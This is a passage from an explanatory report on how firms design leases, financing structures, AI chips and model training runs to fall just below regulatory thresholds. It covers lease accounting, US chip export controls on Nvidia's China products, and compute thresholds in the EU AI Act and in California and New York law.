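Both standards leave exceptions that firms can use, and the clearest is for short leases. According to KPMG's *Understanding the short-term lease exemption* (2018), a lease qualifies in the United States if its term is 12 months or less when it starts, with restrictions on options to buy the asset. At $100,000 a month and an interest rate of 8 per cent, a 13-month lease adds about $1.24 million to a company's liabilities and a 12-month lease adds nothing. Almost immediately, a senior manager at the accounting firm RSM said in *New Accounting Reg Will Lead to Shorter Lease Terms* (2019), a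 property news article, that companies could "avoid the issue entirely by moving to short-term leases". Airlines used to give up almost nothing by cutting a month from a long lease, but an airline that leases an aircraft for only 12 months may lose it after a year. If the airline is reasonably certain to renew, the extra time counts towards the lease term.

The international standard also exempts low-value assets, roughly $5,000 or less when new, such as laptops and office furniture. According to Deloitte's *FASB’s New Standard Brings Most Leases Onto the Balance Sheet*, the American standard has no such exemption.

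Variable rent is a less obvious exception. A shop that pays $30,000 a month for five years records a liability of about $1.48 million, discounted at 8 per cent. If its rent is instead a share of its sales, it records no liability, even if it expects to pay the same amount. Researchers at an American business school found that variable lease costs were as persistent and predictable as ordinary rent and responded little to changes in revenue, which weakens the case for leaving them out. They estimated conservatively that counting these costs would raise companies' debt by 8 per cent on average.

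Studies disagree on whether companies moved into these exceptions. A doctoral dissertation found that American companies used fewer operating leases after ASC 842 and systematically replaced them with short-term and variable ones. The decline came mainly from companies that leased heavily but had relatively little debt, which is surprising if the aim was to look safer to lenders. The business-school researchers found that reported operating lease commitments fell by 3.5 per cent on average, and attributed this to companies applying the standard rather than moving leases off the balance sheet. Even if avoidance caused the whole fall, it would be small next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies used to leave off their balance sheets. Counting leases at 11, 12 and 13 months, like the count of fuel ratings ending in .4 and .5, would test for avoidance more directly.

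After the change, companies' reported leverage rose substantially while their credit ratings fell only modestly. This fits the SEC staff's earlier observation that rating agencies had often added the missing debt back.

### Replacing the 3 per cent convention and the repo test

In January 2003, little more than a year after Enron's collapse, FASB issued a new interpretation on special-purpose entities. It generally required a company to include an entity in its accounts if the company stood to bear most of the entity's expected losses. Chewco, the Enron partnership, would almost certainly have failed this test even with a genuine outside investor, because Enron guaranteed most of its borrowing. FASB kept a numerical threshold but reversed its effect, so that outside equity below 10 per cent of an entity's assets was presumed to be too little unless the company could show otherwise, and 10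 per cent was not automatically enough.

Banks got around the new test too. Some had sponsored entities that bought loans and financed them with short-term debt. These banks sold an outside investor a small note that absorbed most of the expected losses, which were tiny, and kept most of the risk of extreme losses. From 2010, FASB instead asked which company had both the power to direct the entity's most important activities and a significant share of its gains or losses.

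The repo rule needed a smaller change. In 2011 FASB removed the test that Lehman had relied on to record its Repo 105 loans as sales. A bank that agrees to buy back the same or very similar bonds at a fixed price before they mature now records a loan, however much extra collateral it hands over. Companies could still record a repo as a sale if it lasted until the bonds matured, but FASB ended that treatment in 2014.

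### Five remedies compared

| Remedy | Example | What it made harder | What firms can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure in normal use | On-road NOx tests | Tuning a car to one laboratory routine | Conditions outside the official trip |
| Remove the category | Nearly all leases on the balance sheet | Hiding a lease at 89 per cent | 12-month leases and variable rent |
| Add a margin | Outside equity of 10 per cent instead of 3 | Meeting the test with a token investment | Structures built around the new figure |
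| Demand disclosure | Declared emission strategies | Delaying an investigation with false explanations | Incomplete declarations |
| Punish intent | Volkswagen's guilty plea | Writing software to detect a test | Designs with another plausible purpose |

Measuring cars in normal use has the best record on emissions, because a manufacturer usually has to improve the car to improve the result. It works only if the regulator acts on the measurements. Regulators can keep a model off the market because of its NOx readings, and NOx emissions fell sharply. Fuel monitoring has so far led only to reports, and the gap between plug-in hybrids' official and real-world fuel use has widened in every year of data.

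Removing a category is a more thorough fix where a regulator can do without it. Accountants could stop asking whether a lease resembled a purchase, but emissions regulators still have to distinguish clean cars from dirty ones.

A margin is the easiest remedy to adopt, but it can make a rule either stricter or looser. FASB's 10 per cent made evasion more expensive, while the on-road factor of 2.1 gave manufacturers a looser limit. Any margin still gives engineers and lawyers a known number to design to, as the old limit did.

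Disclosure makes the other remedies easier to apply. Testers can use a list of emission strategies to decide which temperatures and speeds to try, and regulators can penalise a firm just for leaving a strategy off the list, as in the Cummins case.

Punishing intent produced the largest penalties, but prosecutors had Volkswagen's emails and a confession. The English judgment of July 2026 shows how much harder it is to prove intent when owners must establish a device's purpose from its software. Euro 7, Europe's next emissions standard, applies to new car models from 29 November 2026 and also bans "manipulation strategies". The European Commission's draft of the detailed rules treats that ban separately from the duty to document emission strategies.

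## AI chips designed to fall below export-control limits

US limits on chip exports have produced the clearest AI example of a firm designing products to fit a regulatory limit. Nvidia, the top American exporter of AI chips to China, has twice responded to the Commerce Department's limits on sales there by making slower chips that fell below the limits. It did so openly and legally.

Companies have a strong incentive to design chips that fall below the export-control limit, because a chip above it needs a licence that officials usually refuse, while one below it can be sold in whatever quantity customers want. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put China's AI market at $50 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

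### The 2022 limits and the chips that avoided them

The Commerce Department wanted to stop China from using AI to develop weapons, but it couldn't know how a customer would use a chip. Its October 2022 rule therefore set limits on two proxies, how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits.

The score for calculating speed is called total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, which was above the limit of 4,800.

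The limit on the speed of connections between chips was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend part of their time waiting.

For the Chinese market Nvidia made the A800 from the A100, and the H800 from its faster successor, the H100. It left the calculating speed alone and cut the connection. Its published specifications give these figures:

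| Chip | TPP | Connection speed | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No |

The H800 had more than three times the permitted calculating speed and needed no licence, because its connection was slow enough.

The delay caused by the slower connection depends on how much time the chips spend exchanging data. Suppose, as an illustration, that H100s spend 90 of every 100 seconds of training calculating and 10 exchanging data. With H800s the exchange takes 22.5 seconds, so training takes 12.5 per cent longer. A developer can tolerate this delay, and can reduce it by reorganising the work so that the chips exchange less data.

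CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Commerce Department officials came to believe chips designed to fall below the limits could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET described Nvidia's chips as legally developed. The department changed the rule and did not accuse the company of breaking it.

### The 2023 revision

*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced the new limits on 17 October 2023. The bureau dropped connection speed as a criterion, so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slowly it communicated. This covered the A800 and the H800.

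The bureau also wanted to catch slower chips, because a Chinese company could buy more of them and still train a large model. According to CSET, officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600, but that alone would have caught old data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips they did not want to control. So they added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. Memory stacked beside the logic doesn't count towards the area. Newer designs fit more calculation into less silicon, so a high density usually means a modern, efficient chip. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more.

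The bureau created a notification band just below these limits. Before selling a chip in this band to China, an exporter had to notify the government, which had 25 days to allow the sale or require a full licence. A data-centre chip was in the band if it had a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92.

Three chips that score 2,000 could face three different rules. A chip with 300 square millimetres of logic silicon has a density of 6.7 and needs a full licence. One with 400 has a density of 5, and the exporter has to notify the government. One with 700 has a density of 2.9, and the exporter can ship it freely.

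The rule also addressed simpler workarounds. Exporters had to count all the chips on a circuit board together, so they could not avoid a licence by mounting several small ones. Chinese companies also needed a licence to buy restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. The rule treated gaming chips more leniently, but a manufacturer could not simply call a data-centre chip a gaming chip, because officials would look at its features and how the company advertised it. The fastest gaming chips, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, still fell under the notification procedure.

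The bureau said the density limit would "preempt future workarounds". Within weeks, Martin (2023) reported in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* that Nvidia had responded with three new chips for China.

### Why the H20 needed no licence

The most powerful of the three was the H20. Its specifications list 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Either figure gives a TPP of 2,368. It has 814 square millimetres of logic silicon, as the H100 does, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.91.

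| Treatment for China | Condition for a data-centre chip | The H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.91) |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | TPP of 4,800 or more | About half the limit |
| Full licence | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | About half the density |
| Notification | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and density of 1.6 to 5.92 | TPP too low by 32 |
| Notification | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Density too low by 0.29 |

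Nvidia's H20 was far below the level that required a full licence, but only 1.3 per cent below the level at which Nvidia would have had to notify the US government. The notification band was meant to let officials monitor chips just under the licence limit. In practice, its lower edge became another limit to design to, because chips below it could be sold to China without US officials having a chance to object.

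Manufacturers can also lower a chip's density after they have made the silicon. CSET points out that they often cut performance during testing and packaging. Switching off part of a chip lowers its TPP but not its area, so its density falls too. The density limit works best against small, efficient chips, and a company can get under it by selling a large chip with much of its capacity unused. That is expensive, since each H20 takes as much silicon as an H100 but does about 15 per cent of the calculating.

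Nvidia could still offer high performance on features the rule did not limit. The H20 connects to other chips at 900 GB/s, the same speed as the H100, because the bureau had stopped limiting connections. Its memory is faster than the H100's, at 4,000 GB/s against about 3,350. Memory speed matters most once a model is trained and people are using it. For each short piece of text in a reply, the chip has to read the model's stored values from memory again, which often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 is poor for training compared with the H100, but it can be good for running models.

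### Raimondo's warning

At a defence forum in California on 2 December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" and it still let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". She also complained that the bureau's whole budget, $200 million, was about the price of a few fighter jets.

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo conceded that export controls had traditionally worked as Nvidia assumed, with the government publishing a specification and companies selling whatever fell below it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023). She wanted a continuous conversation instead, in which government engineers would tell companies what the government intended to keep from China and expect them to respect it. Nvidia replied that it was following the government's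 "clear guidelines" and working to offer compliant products.

Raimondo was proposing to add a principle to a bright-line rule. Nelson and colleagues found that vague accounting standards seemed to discourage companies from restructuring deals. A threat to ban the next chip should similarly discourage a chipmaker from redesigning its products to fit the limits, since a chip made only for China has no other market. But this works only if the chipmaker believes the threat. The government did not restrict the H20 immediately, and Nvidia sold it for more than a year.

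In April 2025, the Trump administration halted H20 sales by requiring a licence. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed, neither of which the 2023 limits had covered. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration reversed course three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. The H20 had not changed in the meantime. Official discretion makes it harder for firms to design products to fit a limit, but it also lets policy change with the government's other aims, and a company can respond by lobbying instead of redesigning.

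### The 2026 rule and the American market

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory and a TPP almost seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, set out the terms. Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. They still presume they will deny applications for chips above either limit.

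The rule's limit on processing speed is more than four times the 2023 limit, but every sale still needs a licence. It is also the first of the three rules to limit memory speed. The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared, and the total TPP shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

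This cap gives firms almost no reason to design a chip only for China. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it can ask to ship up to 500,000 to China. If it made a version with slower memory for China, it could ship none there until it had shipped some in the United States. To sell 100,000 in China, it would first have to sell 200,000 to American customers, who could buy a better chip instead.

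The bureau anticipated some attempts to blur the difference between versions. An applicant has to list the chip's TPP, memory speed, connection speed, memory capacity and peak power use, and explain any change since the model went on sale. The cap applies to chips with those specifications. Before export, an independent American laboratory has to confirm the figures by testing samples from each shipment. The laboratory may not own a stake in anyone involved in the sale, but the exporter chooses it, a weakness that Europe's old car tests shared. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

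The rule is loosely drafted in places. Its introduction measures the cap in products shipped, while the binding text measures it in TPP. The two measures are equivalent for identical chips, but not if a company could count a slower version as the same product. The rule's summary also requires that a chip already be on sale in the United States, but the binding text refers only to the number of units the company has shipped there. A chipmaker might therefore argue that a new chip with a TPP of 20,900 qualifies once it has shipped enough of them in the United States. Officials could still refuse, because the rule commits them only to considering the application.

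The 2026 limits would also mislead anyone looking for bunching. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s and performs about 1,307 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a TPP of roughly 20,900. That is just under the 21,000 limit, much as the H20 is just under 2,400. But AMD can't have designed the MI325X to fit the rule, because it launched the chip more than a year earlier and officials set the limits around existing chips.

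A limit works differently depending on whether it or the product came first. A company designing a product to fit an existing limit gives up as little as possible of whatever the regulator measures and keeps everything else. If officials instead set the limit to fit an existing product, they know what they are allowing, including the features they have not thought to measure. They can still get it wrong, and companies will press them to set the limit above whatever they have to sell. Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision, much as British carmakers had asked ministers for a company-car limit that suited their 2-litre engines.

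### From approved sales to a halt

Large sales did not immediately follow Washington's approval. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress of "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, a Reuters explainer. Exports were low partly because Beijing limited imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

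Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had left the company days earlier and returned soon afterwards. In remarks for a Senate hearing on 3 December, he argued that banning all sales would push China to build up its own chip industry. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of increasing Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk, and asked why the government had let him do it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

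The US government still permitted some sales when Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to China. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, published by The Indian Express in November, reported that Nvidia could still ship the H200 and the H20 to vetted Chinese companies, with a 25 per cent tariff on eligible chips, but not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The H20 could not satisfy a cap based on American sales, so its licences were presumably issued under the separate 2025 requirement.

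### Counting a data centre instead of a chip

All these limits apply to chips sent to China, and they did little about Chinese companies renting time on chips in other countries. CSET pointed this out in 2023 and expected the government to deal with it within a year. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. A think-tank report cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* estimated that rented access abroad supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power by October 2026.

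A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to an estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts on shopping and social media sites.

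This limit counts total computing power, so a data centre cannot avoid it by using more of a slower chip. But it is still a threshold, and an operator could try to stay at 740 chips. To prevent operators from splitting one large facility into several small ones, the bureau counts linked data centres together, much as the American bank rules count a whole group's assets. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients published on the day the rule took effect, advised operators with several sites to assess whether those sites might count as linked. It also advised them to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This resembles what lawyers told companies about leases and came just as quickly, though such advice is ordinary and some operators may follow it simply to comply.

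### Did Nvidia evade the limits or obey them?

In Nvidia's defence, the Commerce Department chose what to measure and where to set the limits, and Nvidia sold chips below them with specifications that anyone could check. If officials thought that a chip with a TPP of 2,368 was dangerous, they could have set the limit at 2,000. The company hid nothing, so its conduct has little in common with Volkswagen's software or Lehman's repos. Designing chips to fit the limits is also different from smuggling, which is a crime. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China.

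Critics can accept all of this and still argue that the proxy missed what mattered. Their case is strongest for the H800, which calculated as fast as the chip it replaced. The best evidence is that the government judged the chips nearly as good for training as the ones they replaced, and abandoned the connection limit after a year. That judgment came from officials who had to justify a new rule and was not a published measurement, but nothing in Nvidia's specifications contradicts it.

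The H20 is a harder case because it has 15 per cent of the H100's calculating speed, which makes it much weaker for training. A Chinese developer would need about seven H20s to match the calculating speed of one H100, and would have to house, power and connect them all. The 2023 limits therefore changed the product in the way officials wanted. But they did not address its usefulness for running models, and because they applied to each chip separately, they did not cap how many a customer could buy. The later limits on memory speed and total computing power partly close both gaps.

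How much any of this slowed China's AI developers is uncertain. They have used chips bought legally before each rule changed, chips made for China, rented chips in other countries and, according to American officials, smuggled ones. A study reported by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell to China. If so, the progress of those models is poor evidence of what developers could do with the H800 or H20 alone, because they also had better chips.

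## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

The US export limits depend on the speed of each chip, so Nvidia could respond by selling a slower one. A compute threshold for AI models counts the operations used in training. A developer that switches from H100s to the slower H20s needs just as many operations to train the same model, and has to train for longer or use more chips. To stay below the threshold, it has to train with less computing or find a way to count less of it.

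### The thresholds in force

The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore the duties that come with it, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, but kept the original timetable for the largest models' duties, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

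California and New York have chosen a figure ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release such a model. Developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also combines the 10²⁶ figure with a revenue test.

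Both states took the number from President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump has since revoked. The order also set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have applied only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million at a low rental price. At that price, the bill would not have applied until a developer used about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

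### The case that thresholds invite avoidance

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, which develops AI models and so has an interest in the question.

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, contrasted the incentives created by compute thresholds with those created by size thresholds for American banks in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. A bank generally wants to grow, so it gives something up by staying small. An AI developer would like to spend less on computing even without a law, and a threshold gives it one more reason to do so.

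As evidence, Ball cited how quickly developers were already finding ways to use less compute. He reported that Cohere had released a model that outperformed the original GPT-4, then about a year old, with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). The Japanese company Sakana AI had combined existing open models into a better one with very little new training.

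He concluded that regulators would face an unattractive choice. If they kept raising the threshold as the largest models grew, it would cover only a few big companies, and smaller ones would soon match those companies' older models with far less computing. If they left it unchanged, it would eventually cover much of the industry.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game, but this holds only for a given design and training method. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which Heim and Koessler regard as ordinary progress, not circumvention. This is a fair answer to the charge of evasion, but it does not address Ball's complaint, because a capable model below the threshold is exempt from the duties whatever the developer's motive.

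Heim and Koessler also count it as an advantage that developers can estimate compute before training starts. This lets a regulator require better security in advance, but it also lets a developer plan a run that stops just below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler see compute only as a first filter, so they suggest pairing cruder proxies with lighter duties. A smaller notch, or jump in cost at the threshold, gives developers less reason to stay below it. It would hardly be worth redesigning a model to avoid sending a notification. But crossing the European threshold brings much heavier duties, which last as long as the model is in use.

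*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also supports compute as a first filter, but concedes that companies might find "creative ways" to account for the compute they use. It lists proposed remedies, such as monitoring compute below the threshold as well as above it, or adding tests based on benchmark scores, cost or energy use. Scholars have found gaps in what the limits count, and Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments have relied on developers' own figures with no independent technical means of checking them.

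### Why nobody can test for avoidance yet

Avoidance of compute thresholds is still a prediction, as no developer is publicly known to have cut a training run short to stay below one. Ball wrote before the European duties applied, and his examples were companies that saved compute for ordinary reasons.

Economists found bunching among cars and banks by counting how many fell on each side of a regulatory threshold. This method needs many cases close to the threshold. Sallee and Slemrod had 249 car models to compare, but there are few large AI models. Suppose 60 models were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a tenfold range around the 10²⁵ threshold. Only about 11 of them would fall within 20 per cent of it. If eight of those 11 were below the threshold, that would be weak evidence of bunching, because a fair coin tossed 11 times lands heads eight or more times about once in nine attempts.

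Researchers would also need to know which side of the threshold each model was on. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from clues such as the number of chips used and how long training took. An estimate that could be wrong by a third in either direction is too imprecise to show that a model is within 20 per cent of the threshold.

The Commission has better information, but only about models above the threshold. A developer whose training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations must report the total to two significant figures and explain its calculation. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its total but does not have to report it. If the Environmental Protection Agency had had fuel ratings only for cars that paid the Gas Guzzler Tax, it could not have shown that an unusual number of cars had ratings just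 good enough to avoid the tax.

A fall in training compute is, on its own, weak evidence that a firm is avoiding a threshold. In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. The reason was commercial, as OpenAI had found that extra training after the main run improved its models more cheaply than a larger main run would. No American compute threshold was in force when GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI had no threshold of 10²⁶ operations to avoid.

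Another approach would be to compare the number of large models with a forecast that ignores avoidance, such as the one in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They expected the world's total computing for AI to grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release. They then divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

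| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The range is too wide to reveal modest avoidance. If developers held back a fifth of the models that would otherwise have crossed 10²⁵, the median would fall from 165 to 132, still well inside the range. The forecast also includes models that the AI Act will not cover, such as those released only in countries like China, and it may include image and video generators that the Act does not treat as general-purpose. It could be too low as well, because the underlying database lists only models notable for their cost, popularity or performance. Kumar and Manning warn that the rules might make developers less willing to release models above the thresholds.

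The companies with the strongest reason to avoid a threshold are probably smaller developers whose only large model would barely cross it, because they would incur the whole expense of compliance for that one model. A company with several models far above 10²⁵ has already hired people to write risk assessments and run evaluations, so one more covered model adds little to its costs. Carmakers could similarly spread a fixed cost over many sales of a popular car but not over a car that sold in the dozens, though their fixed cost came from redesigning the car rather than from complying with the rule.

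### What the Commission counts

A compute threshold is firm only if the rules for counting compute are clear. When the AI Act passed, developers had no agreed way to measure training compute, and the Act left much of the detail open. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) filled in some of it two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

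The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computing that contributes to the model's abilities. The rule settles an earlier disagreement, as Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run. They pointed out in 2024 that later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. At those percentages, the choice of method made little difference. A developer that stopped its main run at 9 × 10²⁴ and added 1 per cent would be below the 10²⁵ threshold either way. If it added 2 × 10²⁴ of later training, it would cross the threshold only if that training counted. The GPT-5 case suggests that later training has become a much larger share of the computing, which strengthens the argument for counting it.

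The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model, so releasing an improved version under a new name does not restart the compute count.

Developers often use one model to write training data for another. Unless the data are publicly accessible, the compute used to produce them counts, even for data the developer threw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. A developer that merges existing models must add up the compute used to train each one, so Sakana's merging technique, which Ball had offered as a way to use very little compute, does not give a low total under these rules.

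Some computing does not count toward the threshold, such as safety evaluations and failed experiments whose results the developer discards. The Commission excludes these because they do not directly improve the model. Leaving out evaluations also means that a developer close to the threshold has no reason to cut testing to stay below it.

For the calculation itself, the Commission offers two formulas. The first uses the hardware:

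Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves. The Commission takes the peak speed of an H100 as 989 trillion operations a second. A developer running 10,000 H100s at 50 per cent utilisation performs about 4.3 × 10²³ operations a day and crosses 10²⁵ on the 24th day.

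The second formula is an approximation for some large language models:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

With 15 trillion tokens of training data (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), a developer could train a model of up to about 111 billion parameters before crossing the 10²⁵ threshold. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and the Commission expects them to do so then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

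The Commission accepts a compute estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent and records its assumptions. Some margin is unavoidable because nobody knows a training run's average utilisation before it happens. But with a margin this wide, the figures cannot support comparisons as fine as those Sallee and Slemrod made between fuel-economy ratings a tenth of a mile per gallon apart.

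A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). For an original trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. Most modifiers will stay well below such a figure because of the cost of reaching it.

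### Making the line less decisive

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced and should carry extra duties, but its developer can contest this. The developer must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and comply with the duties while the European Commission decides. It cannot rely on its own safeguards, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk that the duties address. The Commission will consider how far the model is above the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10²⁵ has a better chance than one at 10²⁶.

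The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but must offer new reasons.

Crossing 10²⁵ operations therefore mainly shifts the burden of proof. A developer must show that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, but the Commission can still reach a model below it by showing that it is equivalent to those models. This makes staying just below the threshold less valuable than it was for Nvidia, whose H20 needed no permission until the US government changed the rule. The safeguard works only if the Commission notices the model, and it receives no routine report on one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and may learn of its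 abilities only after release.

The Commission can also change the figure and add benchmarks or other indicators without a new law, but deciding whether to raise or lower the figure is harder. Better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that these improvements have halved the compute needed for the same result every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 10²⁵ two and a half years later.

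Falling prices and growing budgets are reasons to raise the threshold, because they push more companies over it each year. Supervising more companies costs more, and many of them will be small. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. The Act allows changes but has no formula that would make them automatic.

A threshold could instead move with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning examined a rule that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, and forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models in a typical year. Developers would find it harder to design models to fit this threshold, since it might move while they were planning a run. But they would also find it harder to know whether they had to comply, and predictability was the main reason for using a number.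 The rule would release older models from scrutiny because a rival had trained a bigger one, even if the older models were as dangerous as before.

Some scholars have proposed counting "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. There is no agreed way to calculate it, so a developer and a regulator could reach quite different totals for the same model.

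### Thresholds based on the company

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan later proposed, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to companies instead of individual models. The rules might cover companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research and development. A developer could not avoid such rules by training one model with slightly less compute, and the rules could cover risky work that never led to a released model.

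Evidence from American banks suggests that a company threshold would still affect behaviour, since many banks delayed crossing $10 billion in assets even though the rules would have cost them little. Fast-growing AI companies would have less opportunity to wait. A company whose revenue triples from $300 million to $900 million in a year spends little time near California's $500 million threshold.

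Research spending may be easier to adjust than revenue. Ball's original objection to compute applies to research spending too, because it is a cost. Accountants also have to decide what belongs in the category, and a company near the limit might classify some of the computing it uses to improve a model as part of the cost of serving customers. Most companies would rather report more revenue than less. Splitting a company in two would not help, because California counts affiliates together, as the bank rules do.

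Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A retailer with $100 billion of sales may never train a model, while a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could train a very capable one. California excludes the retailer by also setting a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. It covers the laboratory only in part, because a developer with low revenue must report on its models and safety incidents but does not have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks.

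The exemption matters to start-ups and their investors. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an American venture capital firm, favours revenue tests over compute thresholds, and it invests in AI companies whose revenue would be too low to trigger those tests.

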